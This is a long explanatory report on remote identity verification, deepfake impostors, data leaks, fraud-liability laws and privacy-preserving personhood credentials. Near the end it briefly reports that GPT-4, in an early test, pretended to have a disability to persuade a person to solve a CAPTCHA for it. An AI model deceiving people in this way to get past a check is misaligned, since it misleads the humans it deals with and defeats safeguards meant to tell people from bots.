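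Liability insurance is compulsory in the states studied, so without rival insurers, a large enough surcharge could have pushed every driver into monitoring. This dependence on competition limits how far the reassuring result applies to other demands for proof. A driver who dislikes the device can buy insurance elsewhere. But someone whose employer has seen an incriminating video can't choose a different employer to judge that accusation, and a customer gains nothing by changing banks if they all require the same face scan.

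The data are also old. In the three states that Jin and Vasserman used for their model, no other insurer offered monitoring until the second half of 2016. In 2024, more than 21 million US policyholders shared driving data with their insurers, according to industry figures in Carrier Management's *What if your car insurance reflected how you actually drive* (2026). At the reported growth rate of 28% a year, the number in 2018 would have been about 5 million.

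Most drivers still seem to be declining monitoring. *Despite Potential Savings, Many Drivers Are Too Worried About Data Privacy* (AutoInsurance.com, 2025) reports that 88% are not enrolled, though the site earns commissions from insurers and is a weaker source than the economists' records. If most people refuse, insurers can't infer from a refusal that someone is a terrible driver. Evidence of unraveling would be insurers charging unmonitored drivers more as the safer ones leave, and more drivers then accepting the device to avoid the higher price.

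## How do remote identity checks work, and do they stop AI impostors?

A bank's identity check is harder to refuse than an insurer's monitoring device. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides a remote check into three core tests of whether the identity document is genuine, whether the applicant's face matches the photo on it, and whether the applicant is really in front of the camera. A few products perform each test well, but US government trials have found huge differences between products, and a newer kind of attack bypasses the camera altogether.

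### The document and the face match

Suppose a woman opens a bank account on her phone. She photographs both sides of her driver's license, and the app sends the pictures to the bank or to a company that runs checks for it. Software then extracts her name, date of birth, address and license number. The bank or company now has a searchable record of her details, before it has established that the license is real.

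Telling genuine documents from fakes is the hardest part. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven document-checking systems on licenses from Maryland and California and on fakes supplied with help from its investigators' lab. Only one system met the department's minimum standards for both accepting genuine documents and stopping fraudulent ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected only 0.6% of the genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. A third accepted fewer than 3% of the genuine documents and more than 10% of the fakes.

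Next, the woman takes a selfie. Software converts her face and the license photo into numerical templates and measures how similar they are. The company can now store a fresh picture of her face alongside the license. Face matching works better than document checking. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of the 16 systems DHS tested met its minimum standards, though three failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs.

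Random strangers are an easy test, however. The median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the license holder, presumably in traits such as sex and age. Only seven of the 16 systems kept these errors to an acceptable level. Shufti, one of five companies that met the department's stricter goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts, or one in 5,000, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 for impostors in general. A thief with many stolen licenses can choose one whose owner looks like him, so the rate for similar people is probably the better guide to the risk.

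A good face match also can't make up for a poor document test. If a fraudster's forged license carries his own photograph, his selfie will match it, and he will pass the liveness check without a deepfake because he is really there. To catch him, the company has to spot the forgery or check the license against the supposed issuer's records.

### How well liveness checks work

A fraudster using someone else's genuine license needs a fake face, which the liveness check is meant to catch. An active check requires the applicant to do something, such as blink or move her head. A passive check analyzes a picture or video she has already taken. Either kind can leave the company with more images of her face, which it may keep for as long as it keeps the selfie.

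DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems in 2025. Eight of the passive ones met the minimum standard for accepting real people, but only one of the 12 met the standard for stopping fakes, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from Paravision, rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people and accepted 1.7% of fakes. An active system from Idemia Public Security rejected 4.8% of real people, accepted 3.3% of fakes and took 23 seconds on average. Another active system accepted no fakes but rejected about 6% of real people.

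The choice of product mattered just as much in the department's previous trial. Biometric Update reported that four systems stopped every attack, while one failed against 88% of the printed photos and screens that testers showed it. The median failure rate against those attacks was 2%. Customers have no practical way to know which of these systems their bank has bought.

Howard and colleagues, who include a DHS official, looked more closely at real people whom the software rejects. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on three models of phone, and nine commercial passive systems classified the pictures. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users.

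| Conditions | Real people rejected, average | Real people rejected, median |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 4% | 0% |
| Office light, with the app taking the picture automatically | 8% | 2% |
| Low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 14% | 4% |

A few systems with high rejection rates pull the averages well above the medians. In low light, one system rejected 66% of the volunteers when they used an iPhone 14 and 4% when they used a Samsung Galaxy S22. Only one of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% of volunteers on every phone in all three conditions. The experiment included no attacks, so it can't show whether the systems that rejected few real people would also let impostors through.

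Errors may also be more common for some groups than for others. According to Paravision, DHS found that some active liveness systems made more errors with older users. Paravision won the passive category and so has an interest in reporting this, but the finding is plausible, since some older people would probably have more trouble following instructions to move their heads in a certain way. In the face-matching trial, software from a couple of vendors failed to extract the license photo more often for some demographic groups than for others.

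### Showing a fake and feeding one in

In a presentation attack, an impostor shows the camera a fake, such as a photograph, a mask or a screen playing a deepfake. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds fake video directly into the data stream that the company receives.

Liveness software can spot some presentation attacks by signs such as glare from a screen or the edge of a sheet of paper. An injected video has neither, so the company needs evidence about where the video came from, for example whether a working camera on an unmodified phone produced it. The company therefore has a sound security reason to collect data about the customer's device as well as her face.

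Software that makes convincing live fakes is already on sale. The technology news site 404 Media tried Haotian AI, which replaces a person's face during a video call, costs around $2,000 a year and needs something like a gaming PC. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake wave breaking the digital dam; orgs are busy building defenses*, it took a lot of configuring, but the false face then mostly held up while the man wearing it pinched his cheek, stroked his chin and covered one eye. 404 Media tested the software on video calls rather than bank checks, but a face swap that can handle a hand over one eye would probably also work when a check asks the person to blink.

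The DHS error rates for liveness cover only presentation attacks, so a system with an excellent score may still fail against an injected deepfake. An evaluation of liveness software by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, had a similar limit. According to ID R&D, which sells such software, NIST tested only passive detection of physical disguises and impersonations, using images collected beforehand. These trials therefore don't measure how often today's checks stop the kind of AI impostor that worries banks most.

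### What NIST changed in 2025

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), known as SP 800-63-4, address injection and set requirements for establishing who an applicant is at three levels of assurance. The last major revision was in 2017, when deepfakes were barely known. NIST says the new version took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments.

Earlier drafts already covered masks and pictures held up to a camera. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told FedScoop that the final version added a section on deepfakes injected into the communication channel. When an applicant submits images without a live agent, iProov (2025) reads the rules for the middle level of assurance as requiring the organization to test for presentation attacks and analyze the images for signs of AI generation. iProov sells tools for this, so it benefits if readers think the rules are demanding.

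NIST chose not to treat AI as a separate type of threat. Its controls address threats such as document forgery and impersonation, which attackers can carry out or scale up with AI. That seems sensible, because a control that detects injected video should work whether a fraudster generated the video with AI or stole a real recording.

The revision also expanded the requirements for preventing fraud and allowed for digital wallets that the user controls. According to Biometric Update, it cut the permitted rate of false biometric matches from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. It recommends that organizations keep measuring how their checks perform, and NIST's presentation slides suggest tracking failure rates, suspected fraud and how long people wait to have a mistake corrected. Agencies are supposed to weigh the risks that the identity system itself creates as well as the risk of letting in an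 impostor.

The guidelines are written for government services, though private companies can follow them. In 2026 the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published criteria that turn the requirements into points an assessor can check, according to Biometric Update. The criteria should make it harder for a vendor to ignore injection attacks. The public would learn more from error rates for injected video, like those DHS has produced for masks and printouts.

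### The decision and what the company keeps

While the woman holds up her phone, other software may be examining the phone and her behavior. Jeremy Grant and Zack Martin, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, describe risk engines that combine location, typing patterns and other behavior to predict whether anything seems "off". The bank or its contractor can also keep these signals. The woman does nothing extra to provide them, so she may not realize that anyone is collecting them.

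The software then combines the results and approves her, rejects her or passes her case to a person. A stricter cutoff stops more fakes but also rejects more real customers. At the 4.8% rejection rate of Idemia's liveness system, 480 of every 10,000 honest applicants would fail at that step alone, unless they got another try.

An honest applicant who fails will probably have to supply more proof, perhaps by sending a second document or joining a video call with an employee who checks her identity. Grant and Martin warn that such calls look "increasingly fragile" as video becomes easier to fake. Inaccurate checks are a privacy problem as well as a nuisance, because they lead companies to collect more information about people who did nothing wrong.

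After approving her, the bank could keep a note that she passed and delete the images. It may have good reasons to keep more, since the law can require records of a customer's identity and the images could help settle a later dispute over who opened the account. But storage is often just the default. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security journalist Brian Krebs found more than two dozen identity verification companies that store scanned IDs, and that their business clients often have to pay extra to stop it. A business with no preference will keep the scans if deleting them costs more.

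Retention periods vary by company and contract. YouTube, for example, keeps face templates for up to three years. Checks can also be designed so that companies hold less data. In *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, Woodruff, Balfanz and colleagues reviewed 37 real and fictional products for Google and listed 22 factors for judging their risks. One factor is whether the data are processed on the user's device, which leaves the company with less data to store or lose.

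### The Discord and IDScan leaks

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers had broken into 5CA, a contractor that handled some of its customer service. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). 5CA had used the photos to review users' appeals of decisions about their ages. A faulty age check can make this kind of extra proof necessary.

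SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reported that the hackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos. They had reason to exaggerate because they were trying to extort a ransom, while Discord had an incentive to reassure its users. Discord also stressed that the breach was 5CA's, not its own. That made no difference to users whose passport photos had leaked, and they had probably never heard of 5CA.

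A much larger leak became public on September 1, 2026, when KrebsOnSecurity (2026), Krebs's news site, reported that a service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million driver's licenses from the United States and Canada. Krebs found his own license there and, with permission, those of nine friends and relatives. All nine had been traveling on or near the dates stamped on their scans, and several had rented cars from Hertz. The evidence pointed to IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses.

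Three days later, IDScan confirmed a breach, in a notice that it instructed search engines not to list, according to Smalley (2026) in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*. It later estimated that the breach had affected 13 to 15 million people, about a tenth of the number of licenses Nexus advertised. Whittaker (2026) notes in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* that the company did not explain its estimate.

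Some of the gap may come from counting scans instead of people, since a regular customer at a cannabis shop can be scanned on every visit. But this would explain the whole gap only if the average person had been scanned 10 to 12 times. Krebs's search of Nexus returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, which supports the sellers' count of records but doesn't show how many are duplicates.

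Krebs's license was scanned when he rented a car in June 2025, and IDScan says the hackers had access from April to September 2026. If so, somebody kept the scan for at least nine months after the rental. The sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year, which is longer than IDScan's dates allow. If that is true, they might have taken the scan soon after the rental.

The IDScan case is relevant to remote checks because they produce the same kind of document image and often add a selfie. Many of IDScan's scans, though, were made in person at a counter, and the company's business is not mainly a defense against deepfakes.

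### Do leaked images lead to more fraud?

Identity checks can make impersonation easier if thieves steal the data that companies collect. A thief who steals images of a customer's face and license from one company can use them to try to impersonate her at others. Those companies may respond by asking for more data, which another thief could steal. The customer can't easily change her face or voice as she could a leaked password.

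However, faces and voices are easy to find without a leak. Anyone who posts videos of themselves has published enough material for a deepfake, and the fraudsters in India's warning got theirs from video calls. A leaked license also links the face to a name, birth date, address and document number. Many of the Nexus scans included the infrared and ultraviolet images that scanners use to examine a license, which could plausibly help a forger copy features that an ordinary photograph misses. A searchable collection of millions of faces would also make it easier for a thief to find a victim they resemble.

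There is a market for false documents that get past identity checks. US authorities seized the websites of VerifTools, whose operators made and sold counterfeit licenses and passports that buyers could use to bypass verification, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico). The case does not show that the sellers made the counterfeits from leaked documents.

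The reports on Discord and IDScan don't link any particular fraud to a stolen image either. One reader commented on Krebs's article that somebody had used their license to get into their bank account, but the story is unverified, and the thief could have obtained the license elsewhere. The loop is plausible but not yet demonstrated. A researcher could test it by comparing later identity fraud among people in a leak with fraud among similar people who were not in it. That would be difficult with IDScan, because the company couldn't tell Illinois how many of the state's residents were affected.

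Leaked images can do serious harm without any fraud. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera whose own license was for sale on Nexus, pointed to people fleeing domestic violence and witnesses living under new identities. Someone with an old photograph of such a person could use face-matching software on the leaked images to find their current name and address. Credit monitoring, the remedy companies usually offer, wouldn't protect them from this.

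AI may also make leaks more common by finding holes in the software that guards the data. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, about the same share as before. In September, for instance, Microsoft published nearly 1,000 flaws while the US cybersecurity agency warned that attackers were exploiting two, according to a headline in The Record.

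When the total doubles and the share exploited holds steady, twice as many flaws are exploited, roughly 1,400 instead of fewer than 700. But finding a flaw also lets the software's owner fix it, and neither Discord in its statement nor IDScan in its notices blames a flaw that AI discovered. IDScan says it has since restricted or shut down some of its APIs, the connections that let other companies' software reach its data. Whittaker thinks this may be a clue to how the hackers took so much data.

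## Who is asking for more identification, and what do they gain?

A company that stores ID scans risks a leak like IDScan's, but it may still want them if fraud would cost it more. How much fraud costs the company depends largely on who bears the loss when a criminal tricks a customer. A bank saves little by learning more about its account holders if it can leave the loss with the victim, but if it has to refund the victim, it should keep paying for data as long as each extra pound spent prevents more than a pound of refunds.

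### Britain makes banks refund victims

Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required payment firms to refund eligible customers whom scammers trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Receiving banks generally paid nothing before, even if the scammer was their own customer. The rule gives them a new reason to find out who their customers are and how they use their accounts.

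Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, covers the first year. Among the 23 firms that supplied data, the most commonly reported changes were more in-house monitoring and profiling and greater use of outside tools. Twelve had brought in outside providers, which profile users as well as transactions. These vendors profit from the rule, and the founder of one fraud technology company said investor pitch decks cite it. Several payment firms said they had already planned to spend more because scams were becoming more sophisticated. Liability seems to have sped up that spending rather than started it, and AI was at most one reason among several.

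The value of scams fell by about 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money as a share of their total payments cut that share by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest shares cut theirs by 23% at most. This suggests that liability mattered, although unusually high rates tend to fall somewhat anyway. There was also no comparison group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Some fraud also moved elsewhere. Losses on payments to foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover, grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025.

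Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year because of the policy, most of it on detecting and preventing fraud. Frontier Economics also lists harms it couldn't put a price on, such as delayed payments and trouble getting banking services, but it doesn't list loss of privacy. Customers lose the privacy, so a bank that weighs its spending against its refunds has no financial reason to count it.

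Most of the extra friction for customers came from monitoring and held payments, not from tougher checks at account opening, which the victims of these scams would pass anyway. A victim who refuses to answer the bank's requests for information can lose the refund, because answering them is part of the standard of caution customers have to meet. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for insufficient caution, but one firm did so in more than a quarter of cases.

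The regulator had also expected liability to make firms share data in real time, but the results were mixed. Firms cooperated more on individual cases, but data sharing brings little benefit until most firms take part, small firms face relatively high costs, and efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled. British banks therefore collect more data about their own customers but have not built a common pool. Pay.UK, the company that runs the payment system, is still pressing for one (*Pay.UK discusses why data sharing is key*, 2026).

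### Australia will penalize companies that do too little

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework will cover banks, telecoms companies and large digital platforms from March 31, 2027. Companies that breach their duties face penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims can sue them for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). A British bank usually has to reimburse victims even if it did everything right, so a check that prevents no fraud wastes its money. An Australian bank could still use the same check as evidence that it had met its obligations. The two systems may end up closer for losses below A$3,000, because the Australian government has proposed compensating those automatically.

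According to the Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2026), the draft rules would require banks to verify every customer, verify them again if something raised the risk of a scam, and monitor how people use their accounts. Possible warning signs include logging in at an unusual time or place, and opening the security settings without changing anything.

Platforms would need reasonable grounds to be satisfied of a new user's identity before activating the account. The Treasury says this is not meant to make them collect ID documents or biometrics that they don't already ask for. But it is hard to see how else a platform could be confident about a stranger's identity, and a company facing an A$50 million penalty may prefer to collect too much. The Treasury has asked for suggestions on what the check should involve.

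Messaging services would be expected to look for scams in metadata and device information, though they would not have to decrypt messages. The Treasury lists VPN use, which hides a user's location, as a possible sign of a scam. Many people use VPNs to protect their privacy, so some honest users would come under suspicion for doing so. If a company ran both a social network and a messaging service, a suspicious post on one could also lead it to investigate the user's activity on the other.

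Under its Scams Prevention Framework, Australia plans to make companies report suspected scams to the competition regulator, which can alert other companies. The government expects this duty to take effect by the end of 2027, according to the Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026). In the guide, the Treasury also asks whether the drafts strike the right balance with privacy. In late October 2026, the financial complaints body was still preparing to hear its first scam cases under the framework (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*), so nobody can yet measure the framework's effects.

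Under a European Union deal from November 2025, payment firms would have to exchange fraud-related information, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*. In some cases, platforms would also have to repay banks that had refunded victims, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. That would give platforms the same financial reason to identify their users that British banks now have.

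### Platforms that treat verified users better

Platforms also have their own reasons to identify people. In a statement that the Australian Treasury (2025) released, a social media company said that owners of hacked accounts had to upload an official ID, or a certificate with their name on it, to get back in. The company was also testing video selfies, which its software would compare with the account's profile pictures.

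This is a reasonable way to stop a hacker from claiming a stolen account, but it works best for people who use their real name and face. Someone who posts under a pseudonym, with a drawing as a profile picture, gives the software nothing to match and may lose the account for good. The company blamed scammers who keep changing their tactics. Hackers were stealing accounts long before generative AI, so AI at most prompted this check.

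X rewards paying subscribers with a blue check mark and ranks their replies higher. The company earns subscription fees, while people who don't pay become harder to find. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy this "verified" status without a meaningful identity check. EU law doesn't require X to verify anyone, so it could comply by dropping the claim that these accounts are verified. But if it wants to keep selling the badge as a sign of authenticity, the obvious solution is to collect IDs.

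### Employers that check faces

In February 2025 Dawid Moczadło, a co-founder of the security company Vidoc, posted a recording of a job interview in which the candidate seemed to be wearing an AI-generated face. Moczadło asked him to put a hand in front of it, and ended the interview when he didn't. This test needed no ID or database of faces. But 404 Media's trial of Haotian AI showed that newer face swaps can cope with a hand over one eye, which makes it tempting to buy face-matching software instead.

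Other impostors hardly need AI. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The workers used stolen American identities, and Chapman kept their company laptops in her home so that the workers would appear to be in the United States. Employers have a strong interest in knowing whom they have hired, since they may be paying a hostile government and giving it access to their systems.

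One person could pass a face check at the interview and another could then do the work. An employer worried about that might match faces on every call. This would also record when each employee was present, which a manager could use to judge their performance, and few employees could refuse. Asking new employees to collect their laptop in person and show an ID would take much less data, if whoever checked the ID kept no copy. The employer would have to pay for some travel or get help from a local office, whereas constant checks would shift the burden to employees, who would give up more data.

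### AI companies that ask who their users are

AI companies now ask some of their users for identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company does this to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. Anthropic asks for a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie, in what it calls a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. The concern behind these checks is what people might do with AI, not whether they are deepfakes. An ID helps the company keep out people it has banned because a new passport is harder to get than a new email address.

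Anthropic says it requests as little information as it can and doesn't train models on it. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs such as mobile driver's licenses, some of which can confirm one fact without showing the rest, so users have to photograph the whole document. Anthropic may ask for ID when someone tries to use certain capabilities, and anyone who declines presumably can't use them.

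Persona also supplies age verification for ChatGPT and age estimation for the gaming platform Roblox. It can therefore profit whether a client fears misuse, fraud or harm to children.

Harm to children is the main reason for age checks. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Three weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was building a system to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and that it might ask for an ID in some cases or countries. He admitted that this compromised adults' privacy but said he thought the tradeoff was worthwhile.

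OpenAI's incentives resemble those of a British bank. It may face another lawsuit if it treats a teenager as an adult, whereas an adult it treats as a teenager has to show an ID or accept a restricted version. Protecting teenagers is a good aim in itself, but the company also has a reason to ask for ID when it is unsure.

### YouTube's search for enrolled faces

Deepfakes are clearly the reason YouTube collects data for likeness detection. The company aims to keep viewers from being misled, according to Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes*. Besides the selfie video, YouTube uses images from the creator's uploads. For someone like Varshavski, who has published his face for years, the selfie probably adds little. YouTube learns more from the ID, which ties that face to a legal name.

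When a creator asks YouTube to remove a fake, the staff who review the request may see a still from the creator's selfie video. If several people enroll through one channel, everyone authorized to review its matches can see each enrollee's full legal name, which could matter to a performer who uses a stage name.

YouTube gains a safer platform, and it has extended enrollment well beyond its own creators. The program began with clients of a Hollywood talent agency in December 2024, and YouTube opened it to celebrities without accounts in April 2026, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026). Privacy advocates fear that the program will normalize giving biometrics to large platforms. YouTube answers that enrollment is optional, but it also scans the faces of people who haven't enrolled. For those scans it relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that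 doesn't require consent.

### South Korea's face checks for new phone lines

On December 19, 2025, South Korea's science ministry announced that anyone opening a new mobile number would have to undergo facial recognition (The Korea Times, *Korea to mandate facial recognition for opening new mobile numbers*, 2025). Its stated aim was to stop criminals from registering phones under stolen identities and using them for scams, not to counter deepfakes. Data breaches affecting more than half the country had made such identities easy to obtain (Constantinescu, *South Korea Moves to Curb SIM Abuse With Facial Verification*, 2025).

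The checks took full effect on July 6, 2026. The ministry says the system deletes the face images and related data immediately after comparing them with the ID photo. The Asia Business Daily's *Facial Recognition Required for Mobile Registration to Block Illegal Phones* reports that the government had counted 20,000 illegal phones in the previous year and put losses from voice phishing, or phone scams, at 1.3 trillion won. These losses are serious, but the figures don't show how much of the money was lost through phones that a face check would have blocked.

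Suk-Jin Hwang, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, doubted that the face checks would solve the problem, according to Financial News (2026). Some people register a phone themselves and then hand it to a criminal, and a face check can't catch them because they are who they say they are. The government recognizes this and is taking separate steps against people who lend their identity in return for a loan or a job. Hwang also warned that criminals could use leaked face data to make deepfakes. Deleting the data immediately should largely prevent this if the system works as the ministry describes.

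The final version is milder than the one the ministry announced. South Korea's privacy and human rights commissions objected that facial recognition had no legal basis, and the government then let customers use a mobile ID or a residence document issued the same day instead. Customers can now avoid the face scan with some inconvenience, but they still have to identify themselves to get a new line. The phone companies' trade associations support the plan. The ministry planned to give the scans a legal basis in October, three months after they became routine.

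## Can people prove they are human without saying who they are?

To stop one person from running 500 accounts, a forum only needs to detect when two accounts belong to the same person. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one operator poses as many independent users, for example to swing a vote or return after a ban. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2017 US public consultation on internet rules to which bots sent nearly 18 million comments.

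The usual defenses against bots are weak. Bots can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep them out, or their operators can pay humans a fraction of a cent to do so. Fraudsters can get virtual phone numbers and credit cards in bulk. Adler and his 31 co-authors, from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and elsewhere, feared that institutions without a better option would build ID systems linking people's legal identities to a complete record of what they do online. They proposed an alternative, the personhood credential, which is the starting point for most of the current debate.

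### A credential that reveals one fact

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. A government, a nonprofit or a company could issue it. Adler and colleagues set two requirements. The first, a credential limit, means that each issuer gives a person at most one credential and has it expire or rechecks it periodically, so that a stolen one doesn't work forever. The second, unlinkable pseudonymity, means that the holder has a different pseudonym at every service and nobody can match these pseudonyms through the credential, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

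The proposal needs a credential limit so that one person can't take out a thousand credentials and pass for a thousand people. It also needs unlinkable pseudonyms, because without them the credential would become an ID number that could be used to track people across the internet.

The issuer of a credential still has to check that an applicant hasn't enrolled before. It can look at an identity document, measure a body part such as the iris, or rely on existing members to vouch for new ones. If it uses passports, it can record that a passport number has been used without recording which credential the owner received. People still identify themselves, but to one issuer instead of to every website.

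Cryptographers first proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s, and the term "proof of personhood" comes from cryptocurrency communities. Lending was one reason those communities were interested. Molly White describes how a platform that doesn't know who its borrowers are demands collateral worth more than the loan, because they might otherwise disappear with the money. Adler and colleagues don't endorse a particular system, and they disagree among themselves about how issuers should check people. They disclose that OpenAI's chief executive co-founded the company behind World, which scans irises to verify that people are human.

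### How the cryptography works

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sketches a simple version in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025). It uses a hash function, H, which turns any input into a string of random-looking characters. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody has a practical way to recover the input from the string. Suppose a woman named Ana enrolls.

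1. Ana's phone picks a long random secret, s, and keeps it.
2. The phone computes H(s), which serves as a commitment to the secret, and sends it to the issuer. Once the issuer has checked that Ana is a new person, it adds H(s) to a public list.
3. When Ana signs up at a service, v, her phone computes a pseudonym from her secret and the service's name: n = H(s, v).
4. The phone sends n with a zero-knowledge proof that Ana knows a secret whose commitment is somewhere on the list, and that n comes from the same secret and this service's name.
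5. The service checks the proof and looks for n among the pseudonyms it already has. If n is new, Ana gets an account.

Here is what two services would see, with invented and much shortened pseudonyms:

| Sign-up | Pseudonym | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at service A | 7F3A | A opens an account |
| Ana at service A again | 7F3A | A refuses |
| Ana at service B | C41E | B opens an account |
| Ben at service A | 19D0 | A opens an account |

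Ana's second attempt fails because the same secret and the same service name always produce 7F3A. Services A and B can't connect 7F3A to C41E without her secret, even if they compare records. The issuer can't either, because it has only H(s). Service A can also ban her by blocking 7F3A, without learning her name. Adler and colleagues trace this technique to digital cash, where a similar number stopped people from spending a coin twice.

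A simpler zero-knowledge proof, with one public number instead of a list, shows how the fourth step is possible. Suppose Ana's secret is 7. She publishes 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23. To prove she knows the secret, she picks a random number, 4, and sends 16, the remainder for 2⁴. The service replies with a random challenge, 3, and she answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. The service then checks that 2²⁵ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23, which they do, since both leave 8.

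A cheat who doesn't know the secret could prepare an answer for one challenge but would fail on most others. The service can't work out the 7 from the 25, because it doesn't know the random 4 that Ana added. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error. Real systems use enormous numbers and depend on nobody having a fast way to work backwards to the secret.

Even a flawless proof hides Ana only among the other people on the list, so a list of ten would give her little protection. If she enrolls at 2:03 and an account appears at 2:05, the timing may reveal that the account is hers. Websites can also keep tracking her through her browser, as they do now.

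Losing the phone is a harder problem. If the issuer kept no link between Ana and H(s), it doesn't know which commitment to cancel, but keeping the link means storing more about her. A new secret also gives her new pseudonyms everywhere, so a banned user has a good reason to falsely report his phone lost. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates to limit the damage from lost credentials. But if every renewal comes with a new secret, a ban lasts only until the next renewal.

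### What a valid credential doesn't prove

Service A can check that somebody once enrolled the secret behind an account, but not who or what is typing. So Ana can let an AI write all her posts or run her dating profile. Adler and colleagues accept this, because one person with one AI-run profile does much less damage than one person with thousands.

People can also rent out their credentials. If services don't limit how many accounts each credential can open, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to a bot. With a limit, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts has to rent or steal thousands of credentials, which should cost far more than solving 10,000 CAPTCHAs. Adler and colleagues also argue that people will be reluctant to sell the only credential they have. That seems right for somebody who needs it every day, but a poor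 person who rarely uses these services would lose little by selling.

An issuer could add commitments to the list for people who don't exist. Buterin imagines a hostile intelligence agency producing millions of false identities to sway online votes. Strong privacy makes this fraud harder to spot, because a service can't see which entry on the list belongs to which user. An outsider could compare the length of the list with the population it covers. This would expose seven million credentials in a country of five million people, but not a few thousand extra ones. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits.

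The credential also doesn't free people from pressure to disclose. Adler and colleagues think unraveling could occur among AI agents that act for users, and they warn that posts by people without credentials could likewise be discounted or even labeled as disinformation. Since unraveling goes further when people lose little by disclosing, a free and private credential might lead almost everyone to disclose.

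Requiring a credential that proves someone is human would mainly burden people who can't get one, since those who can would reveal only that they are human. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to World Bank figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and a hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. A forum could reduce this burden by keeping its basic service open to everyone and offering extra features to credential holders.

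### Do the assumptions about AI still hold?

Adler and colleagues relied on two things AI could not do in 2024: pass as a person offline, and break strong cryptography.

Nobody has built a machine that can pass as a human applicant at a passport office, but issuers don't have to meet applicants in person. Adler and colleagues would accept a passport as evidence, since its owner must have gone through an in-person process to get it. Some identity documents have a chip with government-signed data that software can verify. Many driver's licenses lack one, and most software for checking photographed licenses did badly in the US government's trials. An issuer that enrolls people with a photographed license and a selfie is relying on the kind of remote check that Adler and colleagues already thought AI could fool.

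AI can also get a human to do the offline part. In an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model pretended to have a disability to persuade a skeptical person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Enrolling in person is a much bigger favor, but a fraudster could pay people to do it. The offline requirement therefore keeps out software acting alone and makes large-scale fraud more expensive, but doesn't rule it out.

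The assumption about cryptography has held up less well. In July 2026, researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

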